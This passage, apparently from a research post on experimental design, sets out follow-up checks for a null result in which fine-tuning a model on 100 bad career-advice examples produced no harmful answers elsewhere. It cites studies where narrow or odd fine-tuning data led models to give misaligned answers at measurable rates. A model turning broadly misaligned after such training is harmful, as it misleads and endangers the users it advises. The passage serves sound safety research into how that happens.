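| Train on the same 100 examples for more steps | Whether the first run was too short |
| Train on 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples | Whether the effect appears with more data |
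| Put the 100 examples in the untuned model's prompt | Whether the examples can bring out the behaviour without fine-tuning |
| Train on good answers to the same career questions | Whether any later effect comes from the bad advice or from fine-tuning itself |
| Repeat the runs on models of other sizes and families | Whether the result is specific to this model |
| Add a second set of questions and a second judge | Whether the result is specific to this test |

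Running the untuned model and testing the tuned model on career advice take very little effort, and these checks come first because they can show that the original result is meaningless. If the tuned model still gives good career advice, the training failed, and the 440 harmless answers are no evidence about side effects.

The prompt-only test is informative mainly if it produces harmful answers. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which examples in a prompt alone produced misaligned answers at rates of 2% to 17% for medical and security topics, but not for insecure code. If the team's model gave harmful answers with the 100 examples in its prompt, that would show it was capable of the behaviour, and the team would need to explain why fine-tuning had not brought it out. If it gave none, they would have learned little, since prompting and fine-tuning often have different effects.

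The good-advice run matters if a larger dataset does produce harmful answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data, such as text expressing a liking for unpopular music and art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. So a 6% rate after fine-tuning on bad career advice would not be good evidence that the model became misaligned because the advice was bad.

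Testing four models at four dataset sizes, with five different draws of examples at each size, would take 80 training runs. If all the models learned to give bad career advice but still showed no effect at 3,000 examples, the team could claim that this kind of data does not cause misalignment above a stated rate in those four models, with that training method and on those tests. If the effect appeared at 300 examples, their original result would still be correct for the smaller dataset they used, but it would be only the lowest point on a learning curve.
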